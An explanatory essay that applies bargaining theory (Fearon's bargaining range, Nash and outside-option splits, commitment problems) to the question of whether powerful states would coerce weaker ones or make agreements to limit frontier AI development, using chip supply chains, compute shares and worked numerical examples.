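# Unequal bargaining over advanced AI: why powerful states might prefer coercion to an agreement

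## What states would be bargaining over, and what each could do instead

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. A government that wants to limit what other countries do with such systems can negotiate an agreement or use coercion. An agreement sets terms on AI development or use that states accept because each expects to do better with them than without them. Coercion means getting a state to comply by threatening or inflicting harm, from sanctions and supply cut-offs to sabotage and military strikes. Each concession to a weaker state makes an agreement slightly worse for the powerful one, so if the powerful state can use coercion with little harm to itself, a few concessions can be enough to make coercion the better choice.

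Suppose state B is building a data centre to train a frontier system, and state A wants it to stop. A could cut off B's supply of chips, which would certainly end the project but would cost A $1 billion in lost sales and B $30 billion. B offers to stop voluntarily, for a price. If B asks for $500 million in aid, A pays, because a cut-off would cost it twice as much. If B asks for $2 billion, A cuts off the chips. The most B can get is therefore $1 billion, however much the project is worth to it. If B also controlled a mineral that A's factories need, and would retaliate against a cut-off at a further cost to A of $19 billion, B could get up to $20 billion for stopping the same project.

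A's outside option is what it can get by walking away from the talks. B's mineral gives it leverage, which is the ability to make another party's outcome worse, or to withhold something it needs, unless it concedes. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to coercion. Without the mineral, that range is very wide, because B would accept almost anything, and would even pay A, to avoid losing $30 billion, but nearly all of the range favors A. The stronger state is the one that would lose less if bargaining gave way to coercion. Formal bargaining models make B's ceiling exact and also allow for cut-offs that might fail, a risk that A has to count as a further cost of coercion.

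### What an agreement might cover

The usual starting point for an agreement is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI, because chips are easier to count than ideas. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that signatories would cap the computing power used to train an AI system and raise the cap in steps as conditions for safe development are met. The cap would slow progress but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would still improve models trained with the same amount of compute.

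A cap needs verification, which means parties must be able to check that others comply. This could include tracking chips from the factory onwards, inspecting data centres and interviewing researchers. Negotiators might also discuss how advanced systems are used. Few governments would object to a rival using AI to develop cancer drugs, but fundamental physics research is harder to agree on because it could also lead to new weapons.

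Weaker states will want something in return. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone can build it safely. Its proposed agreement would give members access to shared computing clusters for beneficial applications, with richer members paying part of the costs of poorer ones. B could ask for benefits like these, and A would weigh their cost against cutting B off.

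MIRI argues that a leading state should care whether others sign because, if it stops alone, the country in second place will catch up and keep going. Researchers can move to countries outside the deal, and firms there can undercut those that bear the cost of compliance. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, one careless project anywhere is enough to defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint.

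A version of this worry already shapes American debate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, calls for slower gains in AI capability. He adds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian takes up that condition in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer seems to be "the larger, the better". If she is right, no fixed concession from a weaker state will satisfy the leader, a problem the example leaves out.

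The leader may need the other states less than it thinks, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers advance partly by following American ones, so slowing American development would also slow China's, and the US could regulate itself without Chinese consent. That would help anyone who wants AI to slow down, but it would weaken China's bargaining position, because the US should be willing to concede less for China's agreement.

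The leading state may not want any limits on itself. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. His remark makes most sense if AI can bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Chen also reports that the Chinese state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Beijing evidently suspects that a cap would bind only the states behind the leader, rather than every state.

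### Acquiesce, agree or coerce

AI governance researchers use the term "rival AI deployment problem" for the choice a state faces when it fears the consequences of a rival deploying advanced AI. In the standard version, the state has strong evidence that the rival is more than 75% likely to be able to do so within two years. The state can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercion.

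The set-up assumes that a single powerful system arrives fairly abruptly, that states run the projects, and that the worried state knows how far its rival has got. The last assumption matters a lot, because states have misjudged their rivals before. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than the United States expected, and in the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed the Soviets led in missiles. A government that similarly overestimates a rival's progress on AI could coerce a state that was never close to building a powerful system.

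Acquiescence avoids a fight, but it lets the rival decide how safe its system is and what to use it for. Great powers seldom like that, but they have accepted it before. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union in the years before the Soviets acquired nuclear weapons. States outside the great powers are usually expected to mostly acquiesce because they can do little else. That seems right for a low-income country with few chips, but it is less convincing for a middle power (a state with real economic or technical weight, but far less than the United States or China) that makes something the others need.

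A state could make an agreement to pay its rival to stop, with money, compute or access to models. Other states may then become hold-outs, refusing to join until someone pays them more. The payer also has to believe that the recipient will not start again. If a deal fails because a party cannot convince others that it will keep its promise once its power or incentives change, this is called a commitment problem.

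Coercion is attractive because a state can do it alone. It can restrict trade and finance, deny access to cloud computing, sabotage data centres through cyberattacks, or bomb them. But sanctions tend to hurt rich and powerful targets less, and both sanctions and sabotage are more likely to delay a determined programme than to end it. Each failure also creates pressure to try something harsher.

Governments can combine these responses, and some advisers want them to. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. If this worked, the two countries would sign an agreement whose terms the threat had helped to set.

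### Who holds what in late 2026

The United States has the best models. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 through 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI measures the gap by public release dates. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead because American companies often hold back their strongest models for months.

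Another measure suggests a much closer race. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites Stanford University's AI Index as reporting that the US and China had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the top US model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026. A small difference in score can still take months to close, but the two accounts disagree about whether China ever led. More recent evidence points to a wider gap. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months.

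China's dependence on the United States matters more for bargaining than exactly how far it lags in AI. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies are trying to block distillation. If they succeed, China will be further behind without Washington having to offer anything in exchange.

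Compute is even more unevenly distributed than capability. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia, the dominant American chip designer, will ship the equivalent of 23 million of its older H100 chips in 2026, while Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, will ship the equivalent of 880,000. Much of China's compute comes from American chips, which Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* expects these to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

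The supply chain for chips has several chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that those suppliers can stop the whole chain. The suppliers listed in the table come from MIRI's account, and the Chinese figures come from Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours.

| Step | Main suppliers | China's own capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other US firms | Huawei's best chip has about half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022 |
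| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Chinese machines unlikely until after 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Enough for about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 |

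The United States depends on Taiwan for chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips inside them. A crisis over Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China, and it would hurt China more if Epoch AI is right that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks.

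Whether a state is weak depends on the dispute. The Netherlands could not resist either great power militarily, yet no one can build a leading chip factory without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that this kind of leverage can far exceed a country's ordinary diplomatic weight. China is the weaker side in a dispute over advanced chips, but it would probably be the stronger side in one over rare earths, metals that the electronics industry depends on, because it dominates their mining and refining. Countries can also have leverage over each other through the same material. China is the largest source of raw silicon, but Liu notes that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China.

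A state can also lose leverage by using it. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers.

### Better terms, force and durability

People discussing power and AI agreements often conflate three claims: that stronger states get better terms, that stronger states will use force, and that agreements among unequal states do not last. Each claim needs its own evidence because any one could be true without the other two.

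The example of A and B almost directly implies that stronger states get better terms. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on whether advanced AI could end rivalry between great powers, states that a settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties make it.

The claim about force does not follow from this. The same essay points out that even a state almost certain to win should prefer some settlement to a fight, because it can get lopsided terms without the losses of fighting. A does not have to cut off B's chips if B knows how much a cut-off would harm A and asks for less. Powell (1996) reports a finding by the political scientist James Fearon that the distribution of power has no effect on the likelihood of war. Roughly, a stronger state demands more and a weaker one concedes more, so a peaceful deal remains available. Coercion happens only if something else goes wrong, for instance if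 B misjudges how much a cut-off would harm A, or if A does not trust B's promise.

In some models, the imbalance of power itself causes conflict. In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024), the strong side fights because crushing its opponent frees it from having to make concessions later. That motive is close to the one behind preventive force, which a state uses to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A government that expected a rival's AI programme to keep improving could have both motives.

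Whether a deal lasts is a separate question. Fearon argued in 1998, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, that states typically face a bargaining problem, over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then an enforcement problem, over whether everyone will keep to it. Even a very one-sided deal can be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps to it because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, while a perfectly fair deal can collapse if the parties can easily gain by cheating. Finke assumes that signatories cannot switch off each other's data centres, and expects them to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations.

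Inequality threatens such a deal mostly when the inequality is likely to change. Suppose B takes A's $500 million and stops, but five years later makes good chips of its own. B would no longer fear a chip cut-off and would be unhappy with terms it once gladly accepted, and A can foresee this when it signs.

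## Bargaining models: how much a weaker state can demand before force costs less

In the chip example, a cut-off was certain to work, but real coercion can fail. The standard way to allow for that comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon had wars over things like territory in mind, but his arithmetic applies to any dispute in which one side can resort to coercion, at some loss to both.

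### The bargaining range

Let 100 points stand for everything at stake between state A and state B. A gets all 100 if B gives up its frontier AI project and receives nothing in return. Anything A gives B, whether money, chips or permission to keep part of the project, moves points from A to B.

Now suppose A turns to coercion. It has a 90% chance of getting everything and a 10% chance of getting nothing, so on average A gets 90 and B gets 10. The attempt also costs A 5 points, in lost trade and retaliation, and costs B 8. The limits on a deal follow in four steps:

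1. Coercion is worth 90 − 5 = 85 to A, so A turns down any deal that leaves it with less than 85.
2. Coercion is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to B, so B turns down any deal that gives it less than 2.
3. A deal has 100 points to divide. If A must keep 85, B can get at most 15.
4. Both states therefore prefer any deal that gives B between 2 and 15 points.

Coercion would destroy 13 of the 100 points, the sum of the two sides' costs. A deal saves those 13 points, so the parties can bargain over how to divide them. In Fearon's notation, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs are *c*A and *c*B, as shares of what is at stake. A's share in a deal must lie between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B, here 0.85 and 0.98. B can therefore get at most (1 − *p*) + *c*A, or 0.15.

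If a new method lowers A's cost of coercing B from 5 to 1, coercion is worth 89 to A, and the most B can get falls from 15 to 11. B's minimum is still 2, so the bargaining range shrinks to 9.

B's ceiling, the best deal it can get, depends on how often A's coercion fails and what the attempt costs A. B's own losses affect only the worst deal it would accept. Even if coercion cost A nothing, B could still ask for 10 points, because one attempt in ten fails. If B hid its chips well enough to cut A's chance of success from 90% to 80%, B's ceiling would rise by 10 points, far more than the 4 it lost when A's costs fell.

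Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so the cost of coercion can fall even when the losses it causes stay the same. If A decides that B's project threatens ten times as much as it had thought, the same lost trade counts for 0.5 points instead of 5, and B's ceiling drops to 10.5. A government that believes superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage might treat even a serious trade war as a small cost.

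Even if coercion takes only 1 point from A's payoff, both states prefer, over coercion, any deal that gives B between 2 and 11 points. A's small loss from coercion limits what B can demand, but it gives A no reason to refuse a deal within that limit.

Fearon needs three assumptions to guarantee that such a deal exists. One is that the two states accept a single true chance of A winning. If B believes that A would succeed only 70% of the time, B expects 30 − 8 = 22 points from resisting, but A will concede at most 15. Rational states should notice that they cannot both be right, but the disagreement can persist because each has secrets and a reason to exaggerate its strength. Another assumption is that leaders do not enjoy gambling with the fate of their countries, which seems reasonable for most of them.

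Fearon's remaining assumption is that the parties can divide whatever they are bargaining over. He argues that even when they can't, as may be the case with a training run that either happens or doesn't, they can usually divide the compensation. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Fearon concedes that domestic politics rules out many payments that would work in principle, and this seems a real obstacle to, say, Washington paying Beijing to stop training a model.

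The model also assumes that the odds of winning stay fixed. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes this danger as especially severe for AI, because a state with a decisive advantage could ignore its earlier promises.

### Who gets the 13 points

Any deal within the range is possible, and which one the states choose depends partly on who makes the final offer. If A can make a single final offer, it will offer B about 2 points, and if B can make the final offer, it will ask for about 15. An aggressive offer is also risky when A does not know B's exact minimum. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser describes this as a tension between the coercer's aims of winning concessions and avoiding a fight, because larger demands make a fight more likely.

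When neither side can dictate, economists have two main ways to predict the split, and these differ on how much coercion matters. The mathematician John Nash proposed the older one in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It predicts the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. When the parties can pay each other, this means splitting the gains equally. A and B would get 85 and 2 without a deal, and a deal adds 13 points, so each gains 6.5 and B ends up with 8.5.

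Any change in the disagreement point moves this split. If A's cost falls to 1, B's share drops from 8.5 to 6.5. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) uses the same method to model trade coercion. In its model, the state under pressure concedes half the difference between its own losses in the crisis and the coercer's. If B loses 8 and A loses 5, B concedes 1.5 of the 10 points it would expect before costs, which again leaves it with 8.5. The model also includes a norm against giving in, so the public tolerates some shortages before pressuring its leaders. If such a norm cut B's effective loss from 8 to 5, B would concede nothing.

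The other approach models the talks themselves. In a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay leaves both worse off. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain what happens when one side can also walk out. If both sides are equally patient and can make offers quickly, they split the prize evenly, so without coercion A and B would get 50 each. But A can get 85 by leaving, so B has to offer it at least that much. B does not have to offer more, because A cannot get more by leaving, so B keeps 15.

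If A lost 45 points by using coercion, it would end up with only 45, less than the 50 it could get by continuing to negotiate, so B could ignore the threat. Under the outside-option principle, the ability to walk away changes a deal only if a side would get more by walking away than by continuing to negotiate.

The two approaches give B quite different results.

| Situation | B's minimum and maximum | B's share with Nash's method | B's share with the outside-option principle |
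|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion costs A 5 and B 8 | 2 to 15 | 8.5 | 15 |
| A's cost falls to 1 | 2 to 11 | 6.5 | 11 |
| B's cost rises to 30 | −20 to 15 | −2.5 (B pays A) | 15 |
| A's cost rises to 45 | 2 to 55 | 28.5 | 50 |

B does better under the outside-option principle in every row, but it also loses more when A's costs fall (four points, compared with two in Nash's model). The third row is perhaps the most surprising, because making coercion far more painful for B gains A 11 points in Nash's model and none under the outside-option principle.

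The right model depends on whether talks continue during coercion or end because of it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that in wage bargaining during a strike, the right disagreement point is what each side earns while the strike goes on. Export controls that stay in force while diplomats meet are a lot like a strike, so the harm they do to each side should move the split as Nash's method predicts. A therefore has a reason to impose sanctions early and keep talking, instead of saving them as a final threat. Bombing a data centre is more like leaving the negotiation for good, because little remains to discuss afterwards.

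The outside-option result also depends on the assumption that a state can walk out only after rejecting an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Binmore and colleagues report that if a state can leave as soon as the other side refuses its own offer, it can present that offer as final. The model then has several possible outcomes, and the other side believes the ultimatum in only some of them. The even split also assumes that delay hurts A and B equally, but if B's project keeps running during the talks, B loses less by waiting while A becomes more anxious.

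Some evidence for the principle comes from people bargaining in a laboratory. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the principle predicted well compared with the conventional use of Nash's method.

### A treaty that also binds the stronger state

In all of these cases, A only wants B to stop. An AI treaty might also limit A's own projects. Suppose A loses 20 points under those limits because its products and military uses are delayed. If B signs and asks for nothing in return, A ends up with 100 − 20 = 80. If A coerces B and leaves its own programme unrestricted, it gets 85, so it prefers coercion even though B has made no demands.

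A treaty that binds only B can still leave both states better off than coercion. If A gives B 8 points to sign one, A keeps 92, which is more than it would get from coercion or from the equal treaty. B also does better than under coercion, and better than under the equal treaty unless it gains something from A's restraint. If B gains nothing from that restraint, equal limits can be better than coercion for both states only if they reduce A's payoff by less than 13 points, since B still needs at least 2 to sign.

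The less a leading state would lose by using coercion, the less of its own freedom it will give up to avoid using it. If A would lose 1 point rather than 5 by using coercion, it would accept equal limits only if it lost less than 9 points under them. This seems the most serious problem for anyone who wants an AI treaty with the same rules for everyone.

But B may well benefit from A's restraint. Suppose limits on A are worth 30 points to B, because B fears an accident in A's laboratories or domination by A afterwards. B could then compensate A for accepting them. A would need at least 5 points to make up the difference between 80 and 85, and B could give up to 28 and still do better than under coercion. On these numbers, the equal treaty also creates more value overall than the unequal one. However, the weaker state has to compensate the stronger one, and the countries with the most to fear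 from other countries' AI often have little to offer.

It is also unclear whether limits would cost the leader anything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which the costs of racing to superintelligence can exceed the benefits of winning. In that model, a leader may pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. If A is such a leader, the 20-point cost disappears and B's ceiling returns to 15. The ceiling stays there because A could also coerce B and then slow down by choice, so B gains no extra bargaining power.

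*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China and finds that both benefit if both show restraint, but a state that does so alone is left exposed. In one version, rules that made the leader more careful reduced its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the chance for the world as a whole, while the follower kept racing. A leader who believes this should value B's restraint highly. That could lead it to offer B better terms or to coerce B sooner, and the finding does not settle which.

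The arithmetic so far has ignored the harm a state can suffer by signing an unequal treaty. Salib claims that China will never accept permanent second place, which amounts to claiming that signing such a treaty would itself hurt China. Suppose B would lose 14 points from the humiliation of signing away its ambitions, but would not lose them if it were forced to stop, since it would never have agreed. B now needs at least 16 points to sign and A will give up no more than 15, so no unequal deal is possible. If A would also lose too much under equal limits, there is no treaty that both states would sign.

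### Ten states instead of one

A treaty on AI would need more than two signatories. Suppose A faces ten equal states instead of B, each of which could build a dangerous system. Stopping each one is worth 10 points to A, and coercion secures 9 of those on average. A state loses 0.8 if A coerces it, so it expects 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Suppose also that A loses its 5 points only once, however many states it coerces, because most of the expense is in building a system to track and block chips. As a group, the ten states are then in B's old position. They need at least 2 points and can get at most 15, which leaves 13 to bargain over.

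Now suppose each state asks for 1.5 points on top of its 0.2. Each request is small, but together they come to 15, and only 13 are available. A would keep 83 if it paid everyone and 85 if it coerced all ten, so it coerces them, and each state gets 0.2. They could all have done better by asking for slightly less than 1.3 extra, but no state controls what the other nine ask for.

The order in which the states sign also matters. If nine states have accepted 1 point each, the tenth knows that A would have to build its whole chip-blocking system to coerce one country. That would secure 9 points but use up 5, leaving A with 4, so the tenth state can ask for almost 6. Every state therefore wants to sign last, which is why hold-outs are a problem in large negotiations. But if two states hold out, A can coerce both using the same 5 points, and each ends up with 0.2.

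Once A has built the system, it loses almost nothing by coercing one more state, so no state can get more than 1 point. One reckless hold-out can therefore worsen the terms for every state that bargains later, which gives weaker states an interest in restraining each other. If A instead lost a separate half-point for each state it coerced, each state could get up to 1.5 points whatever the others did, and hold-outs would have no special power.

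MIRI believes that one careless project anywhere is enough to defeat everyone else's restraint. If so, all 100 points depend on the last state to sign. If A again has a 90% chance of stopping that state and would lose 5 points by trying, the state could ask for 15 points, as much as all ten could get before. It would also become the most tempting target for coercion.

A weaker state has far less bargaining power if A can replace it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a seller with one item and two buyers who would each pay up to 1 for it; competition lets the seller charge the full 1. Similarly, two countries that can both supply a mineral, or host an inspection centre, will undercut each other until they earn little more than the minimum they would accept. A small state is harder to replace as a potential violator of a treaty than as a supplier to it, because a promise from Brazil not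 to build superintelligence is no substitute for one from India.

A leading state can also go ahead with the states that are willing and leave the others to deal with a result they cannot change. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls this ability go-it-alone power.

If the ten states bargained as a bloc, they could keep their demands from adding up to too much by agreeing on a total below 15 and dividing it afterwards. But theory is not much help with that division. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe an example by the economist Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing how to share a cake. If the players are reasonably patient, any division can be a stable outcome.

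Larger powers could organise the blocs. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as AI development spreads to more countries, more actors will have to be appeased. It suggests building a regime around a deal between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. That would reduce the negotiation to two main parties, but the allies would still have to bargain for their share with the United States or China, the state they depend on most.

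### Pressure between allies

Greenland is a recent example of that kind of dependence. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress that the United States would get the island "one way or the other", although it belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, model the dispute as a series of games. In the simplest, the United States either offers a partnership or applies pressure, and Denmark either accepts or resists. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Danish payoff.

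| | Denmark accepts | Denmark resists |
|---|---|---|
| United States offers partnership | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| United States applies pressure | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better by applying pressure whatever Denmark does, since it gets 3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1. Denmark knows this and accepts, because it prefers 1 to 0. The model therefore predicts a poor deal for Denmark without open confrontation, much as Fearon's arithmetic would.

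The result depends heavily on the payoff of −1 that the United States gets if it offers a partnership and Denmark refuses. Adl and Williams chose the payoffs to fit their reading of the case. If the United States got 1 instead, perhaps because it already has a military base on the island, the game would have a second stable outcome, in which the United States offers a partnership and Denmark holds out for better terms. The game shows clearly how pressure could work, but it is weak evidence that Denmark has to give in.

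Their next game models whether other NATO members would help. Each ally's share of the burden of defending a norm against coercion shrinks as more allies join, so each one waits to see what the others do. Suppose an ally values the norm at 2 points and good relations with Washington at 1, and that standing up to Washington means a loss of 6 points, split evenly among everyone who joins. Leaving aside loyalty and shame, which the full model includes, the ally joins only if its share of the loss is less than 1 point, so at least six others must already have joined. Ten weaker states that promised to retaliate together against a state leading in AI would face the same problem.

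A weak ally can try to lower that threshold by moving first. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's 2025 commitment of 42 billion kroner (roughly $6 billion) to Arctic defence partly as such a move, because it showed other allies that one member was already paying. They add a third game in which Greenland can appeal to international institutions, and coercion becomes less attractive to the United States if the players care enough about fairness and about punishing hostile behaviour.

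They then had eight frontier AI models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion, and the United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of games. The games tested how AI models behave when given the roles of governments, so they do not show what Washington or Copenhagen would do.

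### Paying a laggard with knowledge

A state that leads in AI can also offer a laggard some of its knowledge in exchange for staying out of a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader would do this. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they are not building weapons.

In their model, two states can pay for research in each period. Research sometimes produces a discovery, which brings immediate benefits, and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might also be the one that leads to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that brings lasting benefit to the state that reaches it first and lasting harm to the other. Neither state knows how far away the breakthrough is.

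Under a sharing deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, they go back to competing. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is testing new technology.

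When ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a deal is easiest if the laggard is far behind, and a laggard that is far enough behind may give up without getting anything in return. When these benefits are larger, a deal can require a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, a laggard one discovery behind refuses to stop because it has a good chance of winning. With a gap of two, both sides accept a deal. With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses to share because it expects to win anyway.

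Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer one because it had too little to fear from losing. But if ordinary AI advances are valuable enough, both sides race whatever the gap.

Offering a laggard knowledge in return for not racing often works better than offering it money. If the leader pays cash and keeps its discoveries, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and resume research shortly before that point. The leader would expect this and stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning carries back to the first payment, so they never make the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that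 breaks its promise. In some versions of the model, however, only a cash deal works.

Stafford and Trager also find that some sharing deals survive when one side cannot observe the other. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, for example, the leader can share on a fixed schedule. Secret research by the laggard destroys the deal only in some cases, because the laggard must weigh a small chance of winning against the cost of the research and the risk that an accident will reveal it.

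In the model, the leader can share or race, but it cannot cut off the laggard's chips or attack its data centres. Stafford and Trager list conflict and sabotage among the things that later models could add. Research on nuclear weapons suggests how these additions would affect the payments. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) studies states that try to buy out a rival's weapons programme, and finds that when preventive war is a credible threat, the rival chooses not to build. According to Spaniel's summary in Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, the threatening state does not need to offer concessions in that case, or when the weapons are too expensive for the rival. Concessions go to states that can credibly threaten to build.

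Getting closer to a weapon does not always improve a state's terms, though. A chapter from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) argues that a nuclear programme brings the most bargaining power when a state first learns to make fissile material. After that, each technical step makes the state's promise not to build a bomb harder to believe, so the state has to do more to prove its good intentions. A state that is behind in AI might face the same problem if its data centres could switch from permitted work to a banned training run within days.

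Adding coercion to the sharing model would limit how much knowledge the leader gives away. If A can coerce B on the terms in the first example, it will never give up more than 15 points by sharing knowledge. If coercion uses up only 1 of A's points, the limit is 11. Even a laggard with a gap of exactly the right size could lose its deal if the leader had to give up more than the limit to keep it in.

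## Models of shifting power: why a deal both sides prefer can fail or break down

Coercion would destroy 13 of the 100 points that A and B are bargaining over, so there is usually a deal both would prefer. Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might use force anyway. Each state may have private information about its own strength or aims, the two may face a commitment problem, or, more rarely, the thing they are fighting over may be impossible to divide.

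### Private information and indivisible stakes

Suppose A doesn't know how well B has hidden its chips. If B has hidden them badly, A's coercion would succeed 90% of the time, and B would accept 2 points, as before. If B has hidden them well, A's coercion would succeed only 80% of the time. B would accept no less than 12 points, and coercion would be worth 75 points to A.

A can make one final offer. If it offers 12, B accepts in either case and A keeps 88. If it offers 2, B accepts only if the chips are badly hidden, which leaves A with 98. Otherwise A has to use coercion. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that the chips are badly hidden, the low offer is worth about 92 on average, more than 88. A therefore makes the low offer, and one time in four it uses force against a state that would have settled for 12.

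A takes this gamble whenever it thinks the chance that B's chips are badly hidden is above about 57%. If coercion lowers A's payoff by 1 point instead of 5, the threshold falls to 47%, because a refusal now hurts A less. B can't solve the problem by announcing that its chips are well hidden, since it would say the same if they weren't, and it can't prove the claim without revealing where they are.

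Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that private information explains some of the most important wars. In most models of this kind, a state that knew exactly what its rival would settle for would always concede it, however much that was. Britain's decision to fight in 1939 fits these models poorly. Britain made concessions in the 1930s partly because it was unsure what Hitler wanted. As it became surer, it concluded that it could not satisfy him, and it fought. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, because after a few years both sides usually know each other's strength well. Better intelligence about a rival's AI programme would therefore remove one cause of conflict, but it might also convince a government that no deal was worth making.

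Powell also argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. If only one state can have the prize, the two can draw lots using the odds they would face in a fight. A would win the draw 90% of the time and B 10%, so it would be worth 90 to A and 10 to B, compared with 85 and 2 from coercion. But whoever lost the draw could still resort to force.

### When power is about to shift

A commitment problem can cause force even when both states know everything relevant. Suppose the dispute lasts two years, with 100 points at stake in each. This year, A's coercion would succeed 90% of the time and settle both years. It would cost A 5 points a year and B 8, so it is worth 180 − 10 = 170 to A and 20 − 16 = 4 to B. By next year, B's project will have matured, and A's chance of success will have fallen to 50%. B wants to buy A off:

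1. B can give A all 100 points this year.
2. Next year B could get 50 − 8 = 42 by resisting, so A will not believe a promise to accept less. That leaves A at most 58.
3. The most B can credibly offer over the two years is therefore 158.
4. A can get 170 by using force now, so it does.

Both states would do better if A got 180 points over the two years and B got 20. But A could receive at most 100 this year, so it would need another 80 next year. That would leave B with 20 next year, when it could get 42 by resisting. B might sincerely promise today to accept the 20 and still break that promise next year.

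The outcome depends on how far A's chance of success will fall.

| A's chance of success next year | B's minimum next year | Most B can credibly offer A over two years | A's choice (force now is worth 170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 188 | Deal possible |
| 70% | 22 | 178 | Deal possible |
| 62% | 30 | 170 | Indifferent |
| 50% | 42 | 158 | Force |

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the minimum the rising state can secure on its own grows by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states would save by avoiding force now. Here B's minimum would rise by 38 points, from 4 to 42, which exceeds the surplus of 26.

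The table shows the best case for peace, because it assumes that next year A gets everything above B's minimum. If B could instead give A only A's minimum, A would use force even if its chance of winning were going to fall only to 70%. Peace would give A 65 next year and 165 in total, less than the 170 it would get by using force.

A's losses from using coercion matter more here than they did when power was fixed. In that case, smaller losses worsened B's terms but still left a deal available. If coercion now takes only 1 point a year from A, force is worth 178 points to A, and A uses it if it expects its chance to fall below 70%, rather than below 62%. This rules out some deals that were possible when A lost more by using coercion.

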